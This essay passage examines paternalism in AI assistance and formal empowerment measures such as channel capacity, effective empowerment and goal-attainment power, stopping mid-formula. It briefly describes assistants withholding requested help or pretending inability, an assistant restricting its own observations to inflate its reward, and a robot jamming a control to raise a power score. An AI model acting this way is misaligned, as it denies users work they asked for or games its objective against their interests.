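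Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff illustrate the difference with retirement savings. The Save More Tomorrow scheme asks employees to agree now to contribute more when they get future pay rises. It works because people mind giving up future money less than present money, and because they rarely get round to opting out. The boost that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff outline would teach people simple rules for saving and investing, and ways to imagine themselves as the older person who will live on the money. Some evidence suggests that simple rules work. In one study, owners of very small businesses learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to move it only with a written IOU. This kind of training improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course did.

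Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by removing the intervention. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. In another study they cite, people who learned to turn probabilities into simple counts, such as 3 people in 200, could still do it as well 15 weeks later. The same test works for writing assistants. If the tenant's letters become as weak as before once the assistant is gone, using it did not make the tenant a better writer.

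Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, especially nudges that bypass deliberation. People have to take part to learn a rule for saving, whereas a default can influence them without their noticing. Those offering a boost must therefore be open about its purpose, and people who do not share that purpose can decline. They add that a school would curtail its students' autonomy by making boosts compulsory.

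If a compulsory boost restricts autonomy, then boosts respect autonomy because people can turn them down, and building competence is not enough. An AI assistant that insisted on teaching the tenant to write notices, even after the tenant declined, would therefore lose this advantage, however much the tenant learned.

Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) have since restated the case for boosts in *Moving from nudging to boosting*. Bovens (2025) replies in *The ethics of boost* with an example in which better understanding might lead to more deaths. Out of 200 women, four die of breast cancer if none are screened, and three die if all are. Screening also leads to three women being treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. A graphic that shows this clearly might put some women off screening, and Bovens suspects that this is why Britain's National Health Service declined to publish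 one, although its leaflet gives the main figures in words. He suggests that officials may sometimes want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

If they did, they would be steering women away from a decision the women might have made with fuller information. An assistant that supports capacity would show a woman the graphic if she asked about screening. It would be the less paternalistic of the two. More women might die, but the argument for supporting capacity does not depend on better results.

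Bovens also argues that people can choose to have someone else steer them. Someone who asks their spouse to plan healthier meals, knowing that the spouse may use smaller plates, is still acting autonomously. The diner has learned nothing about nutrition and would fail Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test once the spouse stopped planning the meals, but it would be strange to say the spouse had overridden the diner's choice.

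### Idealised wants, inferred wants and requests

The argument's strength against preference satisfaction depends on which preferences the helper tries to satisfy, and it is strongest against idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if better informed. Suppose the tenant asks for another short letter, but the assistant sends a formal notice because a tenant who knew the law would have wanted one. If the tenant objects, the assistant can treat the objection as further evidence that the tenant doesn't know the law. A careful designer would avoid this by having the assistant explain the law and then ask what the tenant wants. But that also supports the tenant's capacity, since the tenant becomes better informed and the assistant no longer has to imagine what a better-informed tenant would say.

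The argument is also fairly strong against inferred preferences, though less so if the person can see the inference and undo it. If an assistant leaves out the paragraph about money because the tenant has always cut it, it has made a choice for the tenant. If it shows them the draft and mentions the omission, it has only made a suggestion, and step 1 of the argument no longer applies. Step 1 also doesn't apply to a robot in an assistance game that asks before it acts. Helpers also have to infer something just to understand a request, and nobody would call an assistant paternalistic for replying in the language the tenant wrote in.

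The argument is very weak when the alternative is simply doing what the person asks. If the tenant asks for a letter and the assistant writes it, the tenant has chosen the outcome and consented to the help, so writing the letter is not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition. Supporting the tenant's capacity cannot be less paternalistic than that, and it could easily be more so if the assistant gives the tenant a lesson when they asked for a letter.

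Anyone who still thinks the assistant should do something other than comply has to say what is wrong with complying. They might say that the tenant will come to depend on the assistant, or that the tenant asks for too little because they have adapted to hardship. Either may be true, but both are judgements about what is good for the tenant, and proponents of the argument object to preference satisfaction because it relies on such judgements.

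These judgements are easier to defend if the tenant shares them. A tenant who has said they want to handle their own affairs has made independence one of their ends, so an assistant that holds back a draft for that reason interferes at most with their means. This is weak paternalism, or none at all if the tenant asked for it. If the tenant has no such wish, the assistant is imposing an end on them, which is strong paternalism. The tenant would have good reason to prefer an assistant that just wrote the letter.

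### The charge of paternalism in return

Critics can therefore reply that supporting capacity is itself paternalistic. If an assistant could answer a question but gives only hints so that the user learns, it acts for the user's good without their agreement. It is less clear whether it also interferes with their liberty or autonomy, because refusing to help someone is not normally interference. A neighbour who won't write the tenant's letter takes nothing away from the tenant. It is different if the tenant has paid for an assistant that writes letters, or if the assistant pretends that it cannot write one. That pretence is a lie told for the user's own good, which is plainly paternalistic.

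Whether an assistant is paternalistic also depends on why it stops. The coding assistant that Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained leaves a decision to the programmer because its prediction might be wrong. It would be paternalistic only if it could reliably predict the line the programmer wanted and withheld it as an exercise.

Critics also object to the choice of which capacities to support. Nussbaum's list, for example, is a theory of what matters in a human life, and someone who cares little for play or political participation may not want help with either. She replies that people can leave a capability unused. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, notes that a capability theory requires paternalism to the extent that it promotes particular functionings instead of the matching capabilities. Supporters of such theories say this will happen only in exceptional cases, and Claassen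 examines that claim critically, starting with the exceptions Nussbaum allows. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, doubts that anyone can separate capabilities from functionings in the way Nussbaum's reply requires.

Capability is hard to separate from functioning when the capability is a skill. A person can keep the capability to vote without ever voting, but few people stay able to speak French or write a good legal notice without practice. To keep the tenant able to write notices next year, an assistant may need to have the tenant write some this year. Supporting the capability then means promoting the functioning, and the option to leave the capability unused no longer offers much protection against paternalism. This problem is worse for AI assistants than for governments, because much of what people hand over to an assistant is skilled work.

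One way to avoid this is to drop the list and value people's options whatever they are. Heitzig and Potham do roughly this. They note how hard it is to list fundamental capabilities, and instead count a person's ability to bring about any conditions the person might want. This removes the most obvious paternalism, since the system gives no activity special weight. But a designer still has to decide what counts as a separate option. The Forum essay gives the example of cutting an apple into eighths, which leaves the person in front of it with more things to pick up but no whole apple. Whether this increases the person's options depends on how the designer describes the situation, and so does whether the assistant cuts the apple.

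The philosopher G. A. Cohen also objected that a theory of capabilities can become too "athletic" if it counts only what people achieve through their own efforts. A tenant whose flat is warm again benefits from the heat no matter who wrote the letter. A helper that gave no weight to such benefits would impose its own ideal of an active life on people who might care more about being warm.

### Letting the person choose the kind of help

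The simplest way to meet these objections is to offer both kinds of help. An assistant can write the letter and offer to explain how a formal notice works. The letter satisfies the request, and the offer is a boost that the tenant can refuse, so neither fits the definition of paternalism.

An assistant that offers both kinds of help still has some influence over the choice, because one kind usually comes first. If the assistant writes the letter unless the tenant asks for a lesson, most tenants will get letters, just as most employees stay in a pension plan when they are enrolled automatically. If it starts with a lesson, more tenants will learn something, but more will also give up. Asking every time avoids a default but soon becomes a nuisance. A reasonable compromise is to ask once, remember the answer and make it easy to change. The designer still chooses what happens before the user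 has answered, but the effect is small and any user can reverse it.

People can also choose in advance how they want to be helped. Bovens's diner let the spouse plan the meals, and a user could tell an assistant not to write letters for them until they had tried a draft. If the user later loses patience and asks for a finished letter, the assistant faces the same problem as Alice's assistant did with her fast-food order, and the aim of supporting capacity does not settle it either. It helps if the user has also said in advance how to cancel the arrangement, for example by confirming the request the next morning.

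Supporters of the capacity aim can narrow it further, to the capacity to choose. This would include knowing what the options are and being able to compare them, change one's mind, and manage without the assistant if it becomes unavailable or untrustworthy. Somebody has still drawn up this list, but it is much harder to reject than one that includes play, because a person needs most of these things even to decide that they want an assistant that simply obeys them. Someone who does not care to know their options can skip the explanation, as long as the assistant doesn't hide it.

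All of these replies make the two aims somewhat more alike. If the person decides what kind of help to have, the assistant is satisfying a preference about help. The capacity aim then differs mainly in how the assistant behaves when the person has expressed no such preference, and in whether it protects their ability to choose differently later.

### The same request from a student and a manager

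Suppose a student with a statistics assignment due on Friday and a sales manager with a board meeting in an hour each upload a spreadsheet of survey answers to an assistant. In identical requests, they ask it to test whether two groups of customers differ in satisfaction and to write up the result in one paragraph. Nothing in the spreadsheets shows which user is the student and which is the manager.

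An assistant that acts on the stated request writes a paragraph for both the manager and the student. It treats neither of them paternalistically, because both consented. The manager goes into the meeting prepared, but the student hands in the paragraph and may not know how to run the test in the exam.

An assistant that acts on inferred preferences might see a file called "assignment 4", conclude that its owner wants to learn, and reply with hints. Students often want to learn, but this one may already know the material well and be short of time because of a sick child. The file might also belong to a lecturer who is preparing a model answer. An assistant that acts on idealised preferences would be even more confident that a wiser student would want the hints, and a protest would be less likely to change its approach.

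An assistant that took capacity to mean independence would teach both the student and the manager. The manager would spend the hour learning the difference between means and medians and arrive at the meeting with an incomplete answer, so the lesson would reduce what the manager could do that day. Learning the test may not save time in the long run either. If it takes three hours to learn and 20 minutes to run by hand, while the assistant needs five minutes, the manager will never recover the three hours. It might still be worth learning enough to notice when the assistant has used the wrong test, which would take far less than three hours and would also help the student.

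The best response to the manager and the student is probably the same. The assistant writes the paragraph, adds a sentence on which test it used and what would make that test unsuitable, and offers to go through the steps. The manager can read the extra sentence in a few seconds, the student can accept the offer or not, and neither has to explain who they are.

Some students will take the paragraph and learn nothing. If the student had switched on a study mode that withholds answers, the assistant could hold back without being paternalistic, because the student would have agreed to it. Refusing because the university forbids this kind of help would not be paternalistic either, since the reason would be fairness to other students. Without such an agreement or rule, withholding the paragraph for the student's own good is paternalistic, at least if the student was entitled to expect an answer.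 That may be easy to defend if the student is twelve, but it is much harder if the student is thirty and has a sick child at home.

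## Empowerment as control over future states

A designer who wants an assistant to support people's capacity has to specify how to measure it. Most of the technical research uses a measure from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. The measure treats a person's actions as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received. A person has a lot of control if someone who saw only the later state could work out what they had done.

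### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose the landlord has finally repaired the tenant's heating, and it has one control with two settings, on and off. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone looks. If each outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. If the radiators are warm nine days in ten, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits. This is less than for a coin, because anyone who guesses "warm" will usually be right.

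Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the setting the tenant chooses and S the state of the radiators an hour later. Then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the radiators that remains once the setting is known. If the tenant chooses on and off equally often and the control always works, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the setting carries 1 bit of information. If the heating does the opposite of what the control says one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the setting carries only 0.53. A 10% failure rate costs almost half the information because nobody can tell which times the control failed.

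Mutual information also depends on the tenant's habits. With the faulty control, a tenant who chooses "on" nine times in ten sends only 0.21 bits. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest value that any way of choosing could give:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing each setting. Choosing on and off equally often maximizes the mutual information for both controls, so their capacities are 1 bit and 0.53 bits, whichever settings the tenant actually chooses.

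Channel capacity does not depend on what the outcomes mean to anyone. A control wired backwards, so that it always does the opposite of its label, has a capacity of 1 bit because its effects are perfectly predictable. A control that does the opposite of its label half the time, at random, has the lowest possible capacity, 0 bits. Using capacity to measure empowerment in effect assumes that people know what their actions do. A tenant who doesn't know that the heating control is wired backwards may have a full bit of capacity but still end up with a cold flat.

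### The original definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its next n actions and what its sensors register after them:

empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

"All Else Being Equal, Be Empowered" sought a single function that could guide any animal or robot, so that designers would not need to write a new one for every body and task. It was not written with AI assistants in mind. The paper notes that money, status among chimpanzees and the number of available moves in Othello all let whoever has them do many different things later. It therefore proposes that an agent with no better guide should keep its options open, and hypothesises that such a function could help individuals survive.

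Their simplest example is an agent on an endless square grid that can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Nothing is random and the agent senses its own position, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. It can reach 5 cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 different sequences of five actions, but most end in the same place as another sequence and so don't increase the agent's empowerment.

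Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A box that cannot move blocks some paths and lowers the agent's empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also decides where the box ends up. But if the agent cannot sense the box, being able to push it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment.

Research on assistants usually replaces the sensors with the state of the world, and this changes what counts as control. Suppose the heating control also altered the pressure in a pipe that the tenant never sees. This would add nothing to the tenant's empowerment under the original definition, but a measure based on the full state would count it.

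The definition also fixes all n actions in advance, and Du and colleagues point out that the agent gets no feedback while it carries them out. A tenant who finds the radiators cold can try the control again, so the measure can understate the control of people who watch what happens and adjust.

### From an agent's own options to a person's

A robot that maximised its own empowerment would look after itself but do little for the people around it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should also act to increase a human's empowerment. They wanted to keep the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, without requiring a robot to understand a word like "harm". An injured person can usually do less, and a dead person's empowerment is zero, so a robot that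 maintains human empowerment has a reason to protect people.

In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far from both the person and the laser, small changes in its position don't affect the person's empowerment.

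Salge and Polani also define transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It rises when the robot stays within the person's influence and responds consistently. For example, a robot that copies the person's movements whenever it can see them gives the person control over where it goes. This measure counts what people can do through the robot, so a robot could score well by reliably following gestures, whatever those gestures meant.

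The distribution over actions that achieves channel capacity is used only to calculate empowerment, and nobody is expected to follow it. For a person standing at the top of a cliff, the calculation may count jumping off as an option. The robot uses the resulting number to compare situations, so counting that option gives it no reason to push the person off.

Du and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a person and four doors. With every door shut, the person can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With B open, they have two possible outcomes, which gives 1 bit. With B and C open, they can stay, enter B or enter C, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Also opening A, which is too small, or D, which leads to the same place as C, adds nothing.

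A second route does increase empowerment if the first is unreliable. If door C jammed half the time and left the person where they were, the person would have about 1.17 bits with B and C open. Opening a reliable door D would bring them back to 1.58 bits.

Salge and Polani acknowledge that to do this, the robot must recognise the person and know what they can do, what they can perceive and how the world will respond. The designer also has to choose how far ahead the robot looks. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would miss the value of a restriction whose benefits come years later, such as an environmental law. This choice can also determine whether a statistics lesson counts as a gain or a loss for the sales manager with a board meeting in an hour.

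### Effective empowerment

Channel capacity depends on the best possible way a person could use their actions, even if they have never tried it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces it with effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about future states given how the person and the assistant actually behave.

At each step t, the measure takes the mutual information between the person's action a_t and a later state s⁺, given the current state s_t. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead, about ten on average if the discount factor γ is 0.9. The assistant then tries to maximise the discounted sum

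effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

where E is the average over what happens when the person follows their policy and the assistant follows its own. Because of the sum, the assistant has a reason to bring the person to places where their later choices will also make a difference. If every choice carried 0.47 bits, for example, the total with γ = 0.9 would be 4.7 bits.

Suppose a tenant with a reliable heating control chooses "on" 90% of the time. The information in each choice is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it raises the probability of the result. Choosing "on" raises the probability of warm radiators from 90% to 100%, which gives log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. Choosing "off" raises the probability of cold radiators from 10% to 100%, which gives log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.47 bits, less than half the control's 1-bit capacity. A tenant who always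 chooses "on" has an effective empowerment of 0.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also describes the mutual information geometrically, as the distance from the average future to the furthest future the person could bring about. This is correct when the person's choice of actions achieves channel capacity, but not in general. For the tenant who chooses "on" 90% of the time, the furthest future is 3.32 bits from the average, but the mutual information is 0.47 bits.

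Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate than channel capacity. An assistant can learn it from recordings of what people did and what happened next, without searching through every way they might have acted. An assistant that maximizes it also focuses its help on things people do. If the tenant never uses the balcony, clearing a path to it adds little to their effective empowerment.

As a measure of freedom, though, this score has odd consequences. The tenant who always wants the heating on scores zero, despite being as free as anyone else to turn it off. The score would not change if the assistant disabled the "off" setting. A fire exit that nobody has ever used would also add almost nothing to the score. The assistant could even raise the tenant's score from 0 to 1 bit by making them so unsure of what they wanted that they chose at random, although this would give them no new options.

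The measure is easier to defend for a group. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* allows the person's reward to represent a population with different goals. If nine tenants in ten want the heating on, every tenant may be completely decided, but the assistant does not know in advance which kind it will meet. The 0.47 bits then reflect the variety among tenants, and disabling the "off" setting would lower the score. An assistant that learned only from one decided tenant would still give that tenant a score of zero.

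### Counting, variance and choice

In a small world, a program can calculate channel capacity exactly with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm needs the probability of every result of every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five possible actions, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps.

The simplest shortcut is to count the states a person could reach. For their grid world, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 action sequences and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. This equals the channel capacity if nothing is random and the simulations find every reachable state. In a noisy world, it can greatly overestimate the capacity. Heating that came on at random would have two reachable states and score 1 bit, even though the tenant had no control over it.

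Counting distinct end states doesn't work for a system whose position varies continuously, such as a spacecraft, because almost every simulation ends in a slightly different place. Du and colleagues instead used a rougher proxy. They simulated many possible futures from the current state, wrote each end state as a list of numbers, and used the variance of these lists in place of empowerment in the assistant's reward. The calculation is fast enough to train an assistant while a real person is using it. For a simulated pendulum, the proxy was highest when the pendulum stood upright, which is also where true empowerment is highest.

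Du and colleagues note that the proxy assumes noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. Even without noise, variance and empowerment can disagree. Suppose a person can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre corridor. They have 1 bit of empowerment, and their possible positions have a variance of 25. If they can stop at any of the eleven metre marks, their empowerment rises to 3.46 bits but the variance falls to 10. An assistant that maximised variance would leave the person with only the two ends.

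Both of these methods need a simulator that can try out actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They call the agent that receives help the leader, and propose three measures of its choice:

- discrete choice, the number of states that the leader can reach in n steps when it follows its own policy;
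- entropic choice, the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also reflects how likely each state is;
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action.

Immediate choice is the simplest to calculate, and equals entropic choice one step ahead if each action leads to a different state. Franzmeyer and colleagues also show that if empowerment is calculated for the leader's own policy, without searching for a maximum, it equals entropic choice minus the uncertainty about the resulting state that remains once the leader's actions are known. The two are equal when actions completely determine the results. Otherwise, entropic choice is higher because it includes random variation that the leader doesn't control.

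A similar problem arises if the state includes the positions of both agents, because the helper could then raise the state's entropy by moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by measuring the entropy given the helper's actions, so that only variation not explained by those actions counts.

The heating control shows how far the measures can disagree. All the values here are in bits, one step ahead, and reachable states count what the tenant could do as well as what they usually do:

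| Situation | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Reachable states (log₂) | Entropic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control works, tenant uses both settings equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control works, tenant chooses "on" 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Control works, tenant always chooses "on" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control fails 10% of the time, tenant uses both settings equally | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
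| Heating comes on at random half the time, whatever the setting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A tenant who has working heating and always makes the same choice scores lower on entropic choice than a tenant whose heating doesn't respond to their choices. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the problem of the consistent tenant by assuming that the leader favours better actions but sometimes takes others. This assumption is reasonable for many simulated agents, but a tenant who hates the cold may never choose "off".

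### Learning to recognise a person's influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment with a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It is designed for settings such as video games, where there are too many possible states to count. Neural networks produce three representations, each of which is a list of numbers:

- φ describes the current state together with the actions of both the person and the assistant;
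- φ′ describes the current state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's action;
- ψ describes a later state.

The networks learn by contrasting real pairs with mismatched ones. A real pair is a recorded moment and a state that came later, and the system makes mismatched pairs by shuffling the real ones. Training adjusts the networks so that the two representations in a real pair have a high inner product and those in a mismatched pair have a low one. Each representation is a list of numbers, and the inner product is found by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results.

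After enough training, the inner product of φ and ψ estimates how much more likely the later state is after this moment than it is in general, on a logarithmic scale. The inner product of φ′ and ψ estimates the same thing without knowing what the person did. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the difference that the person's action made. ESR uses this difference as the assistant's reward:

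reward = (φ − φ′) · ψ

For the tenant who chooses "on" 90% of the time, an accurate version of this reward would be 0.15 bits when they turn the heating on and 3.32 bits when they turn it off, ignoring a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Its average over many choices is the 0.47 bits calculated earlier. The system alternates between improving the representations and improving the assistant's policy with reinforcement learning.

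ESR does not need a list of the person's possible goals or a simulator that predicts the results of every action. The assistant must see what the person does, though, which is simple in a game and harder in a kitchen. The method also assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its reward without helping.

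### Stopping where the programmer has a decision to make

Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. Their method, Empower, is based on the idea that people have little influence while they type something predictable. If the assistant types the predictable part for them, they sooner reach a choice that matters.

Empower prepares its training examples as follows:

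1. It takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point.
2. A language model reads the text before the cut and calculates the probability of the text that actually comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. Empower keeps the longest continuation that satisfies −log₂ P(continuation) < η, where η (eta) is a threshold chosen by the designer.
4. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop.

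Suppose a programmer is writing a function that sorts a list of scores. The finished program continues with "return sorted(scores, reverse=True)", which puts the highest score first. Closing the bracket after "scores" would have put the lowest first. With some invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Next piece of code | Probability | −log₂ of the probability | Running total |
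|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| sorted( | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| scores | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| , reverse=True) | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32 in their experiments with simulated programmers. This threshold allows a continuation only if the language model assigns the whole continuation a probability of at least about 80%. The assistant therefore learns to write "return sorted(scores" and leave the sort order to the programmer.

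The study with real programmers used a threshold of 4, which participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer. This allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16. A decision between two equally likely options adds 1 bit to the total, so the assistant can learn to make three such decisions without stopping. With this threshold it would also have chosen the order of the scores. The pilot participants evidently liked having the assistant make some decisions for them.

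Several approximations separate Empower from the definition that Klyubin and colleagues gave:

- It starts from effective empowerment, so it considers what the programmer is likely to write and not everything they could write.
- It considers one action at a time and drops the discounted sum over later steps.
- It replaces mutual information with the entropy of the programmer's next action. Entropy is an upper bound, since an action cannot carry more information about the future than the action itself contains.
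- It estimates this entropy from the one continuation in the program, without averaging over the others that a programmer might have written.
- It uses a language model's probabilities in place of the programmer's own.

Entropy doesn't distinguish a decision that affects how the program works from the choice of a variable name, so the assistant will tend to stop at either if it is hard to predict. Mutual information would not necessarily help, because the name also remains in the later text and so carries information about it.

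Using a single continuation can hide a decision. If programmers choose one of two options 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, which is above the lower threshold. But nine programs in ten contain the common option, which adds only 0.15 bits to the total. The assistant therefore usually learns to write that option without stopping, and a programmer who wanted the other one has to notice and change it.

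The running total can also stop the assistant where there is nothing to decide. If every token has a probability of 99%, the total passes 0.32 at the 23rd token, so the assistant learns to stop after 22, even though the 23rd is as predictable as the others.

The language model that supplied the probabilities received the code so far but not the problem the programmer was trying to solve. Another language model wrote the training solutions, one for each of 4,138 programming problems. The assistant therefore learned where code is predictable to a language model. This is probably a fair guide to routine code, but it is a worse guide to what a particular programmer would regard as a decision, especially one who works in an unusual way.

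## Power as the ability to reach many goals

A person can influence what happens next without being able to get what they want, like the tenant whose heating control was wired backwards. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of goal-attainment power that counts the possible goals a person could reach and gives more weight to those they could reach reliably. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham derived most of this measure from axioms.

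Channel capacity and goal-attainment power can rank the same options in opposite orders. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that can give a person either a board of seven switches, which affect nothing the person cares about, or access to four goals. The person has three moves. With the board, they can flip one switch or do nothing at each move, so their channel capacity is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, but they cannot reach any goal. With access to the goals, they can reach one of the four at the first, second or third move, or none at all. That makes 13 possible histories and a channel capacity of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised channel capacity would give the person the switches.

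### Capability and power

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states, the ones in which the person would have what they wanted. In state s, the person's capability C for a goal g is

C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] if it does not

where s′ is the next state, E is an average and γ is a discount factor below 1. If everything ends without the goal, C is 0. In effect, C is the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a deduction for delay. If the tenant would get the heating repaired with probability 0.8 after three steps, and γ is 0.99, then C = 0.8 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.78.

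The average depends on a model of what the person would do if they had that goal, including the mistakes they would make. The robot calculates C for every goal on a list, without estimating which one the person actually has. The person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2.

In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person might want either. If the robot labels two buttons "A" and "B" and keeps its promise to do the task the person selects, the person can get whichever they want, so their power is I = log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If the robot does A without waiting, the person can get A but not B, so I = log₂(1 + 0) = 0. If the robot leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person has to guess and would reach either goal half the time, so I = log₂(0.25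 + 0.25) = −1 bit. Channel capacity, which ignores what people know, is 1 bit whether or not the buttons are labelled. A robot that maximised goal-attainment power would therefore have a reason to label its buttons, and more generally to make binding promises about how it will respond to people.

A value of −1 bit is possible only if nothing else counts as a goal. The 2026 paper requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so the person always has at least one goal that is already met, and power never falls below zero. Adding one such goal to each of the three cases changes the values to 1.58, 1 and 0.58 bits, in the same order as before.

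The tenant's heating shows the other differences. The two possible goals are a warm flat and a cold one, and the values leave out discounting and any goal that already holds:

| Situation | Channel capacity (bits) | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Control works, whatever the tenant usually chooses | 1 | 1 |
| Control does the opposite 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Control does the opposite 30% of the time | 0.12 | −0.03 |
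| Heating always on | 0 | 0 |
| Heating on at random half the time | 0 | −1 |
| Control works backwards and the tenant doesn't know | 1 | no goal within reach |

A tenant who always chooses "on" scores zero under effective empowerment but keeps their full bit of power, because the calculation of power includes what they would do if they wanted the flat cold.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for C. For example, C must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it must depend on the capabilities the person might have one step later. The axioms narrow down the formula, but they would also allow γ times the square root of the average squared capability, which would score an even chance of reaching a goal at the next step as 0.71γ instead of 0.5γ. Heitzig and Potham choose the plain average because it is simplest. They call this a "pragmatic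 choice" and say that stricter axioms would be hard to defend.

The formula for I depends less on choices of this kind. Seven axioms lead to it in four stages:

1. Power depends continuously on the capabilities and rises with each of them, the names of the goals don't matter, goals with unchanged capabilities don't affect a comparison, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Power must then depend on a sum with one term for each goal.
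2. Shifting capability from a harder goal to an easier one raises power. The terms must therefore grow faster than C itself.
3. Discounting every capability equally doesn't change which situation gives more power. Each term must then be C^ζ, with ζ above 1.
4. If two situations have nothing to do with each other, the person's power in both together is the sum of their power in each. This gives the logarithm.

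In 2025, Heitzig and Potham simply chose the logarithm and called it "somewhat arbitrary". The logarithm never affects which of two situations gives one person more power, but it matters when a robot weighs one person's power against another's.

The second stage is the easiest to dispute. Most people would agree that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. But in the table, heating that is always on scores 0 bits, while a control that works 70% of the time scores −0.03. A robot with ζ = 2 would therefore have a reason to jam the unreliable control at "on", leaving the tenant no say over the heating. The robot would keep the control only if it worked more than about 71% of the time. With ζ = 1.1 the threshold is about 53%, and with ζ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, any control that works more than half the time is better than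 none.

Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If the outcome is completely random whatever the person does, ζ = 2 gives the opposite value, −log₂ k. This symmetry does not show how much choice people would give up for reliability.

The list of goals matters even more than ζ. The board of switches scores badly only because its settings are not on the list. If every state counted as a goal, a person with the board could reach 64 different settings in three moves, for 6 bits, while a person with access to the four goals could reach only five states, counting the one they start in, for 2.32 bits. The robot would then give the person the switches. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, and acknowledge that the list could be distorted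 if some goals appear in many more variations than others. The robot would need a good idea of what people tend to want, though not of what this particular tenant wants.

Even when the list suits both measures, they often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations with a single choice, counted every outcome as a goal and set ζ to 1. Their results imply that channel capacity and goal-attainment power would rank about 79% of pairs of situations in the same order. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) bring the information-theoretic approach closer to counting achievements by treating an agent's own empowerment as the number of skills it could carry out from a state. However, those skills may not serve anyone's goals.

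### How many options to offer

Because C includes people's mistakes, a longer menu can reduce a person's power. Suppose an assistant offers the tenant k different letters, exactly one of which suits what the tenant wants. Heitzig and Potham assume that the tenant picks it with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

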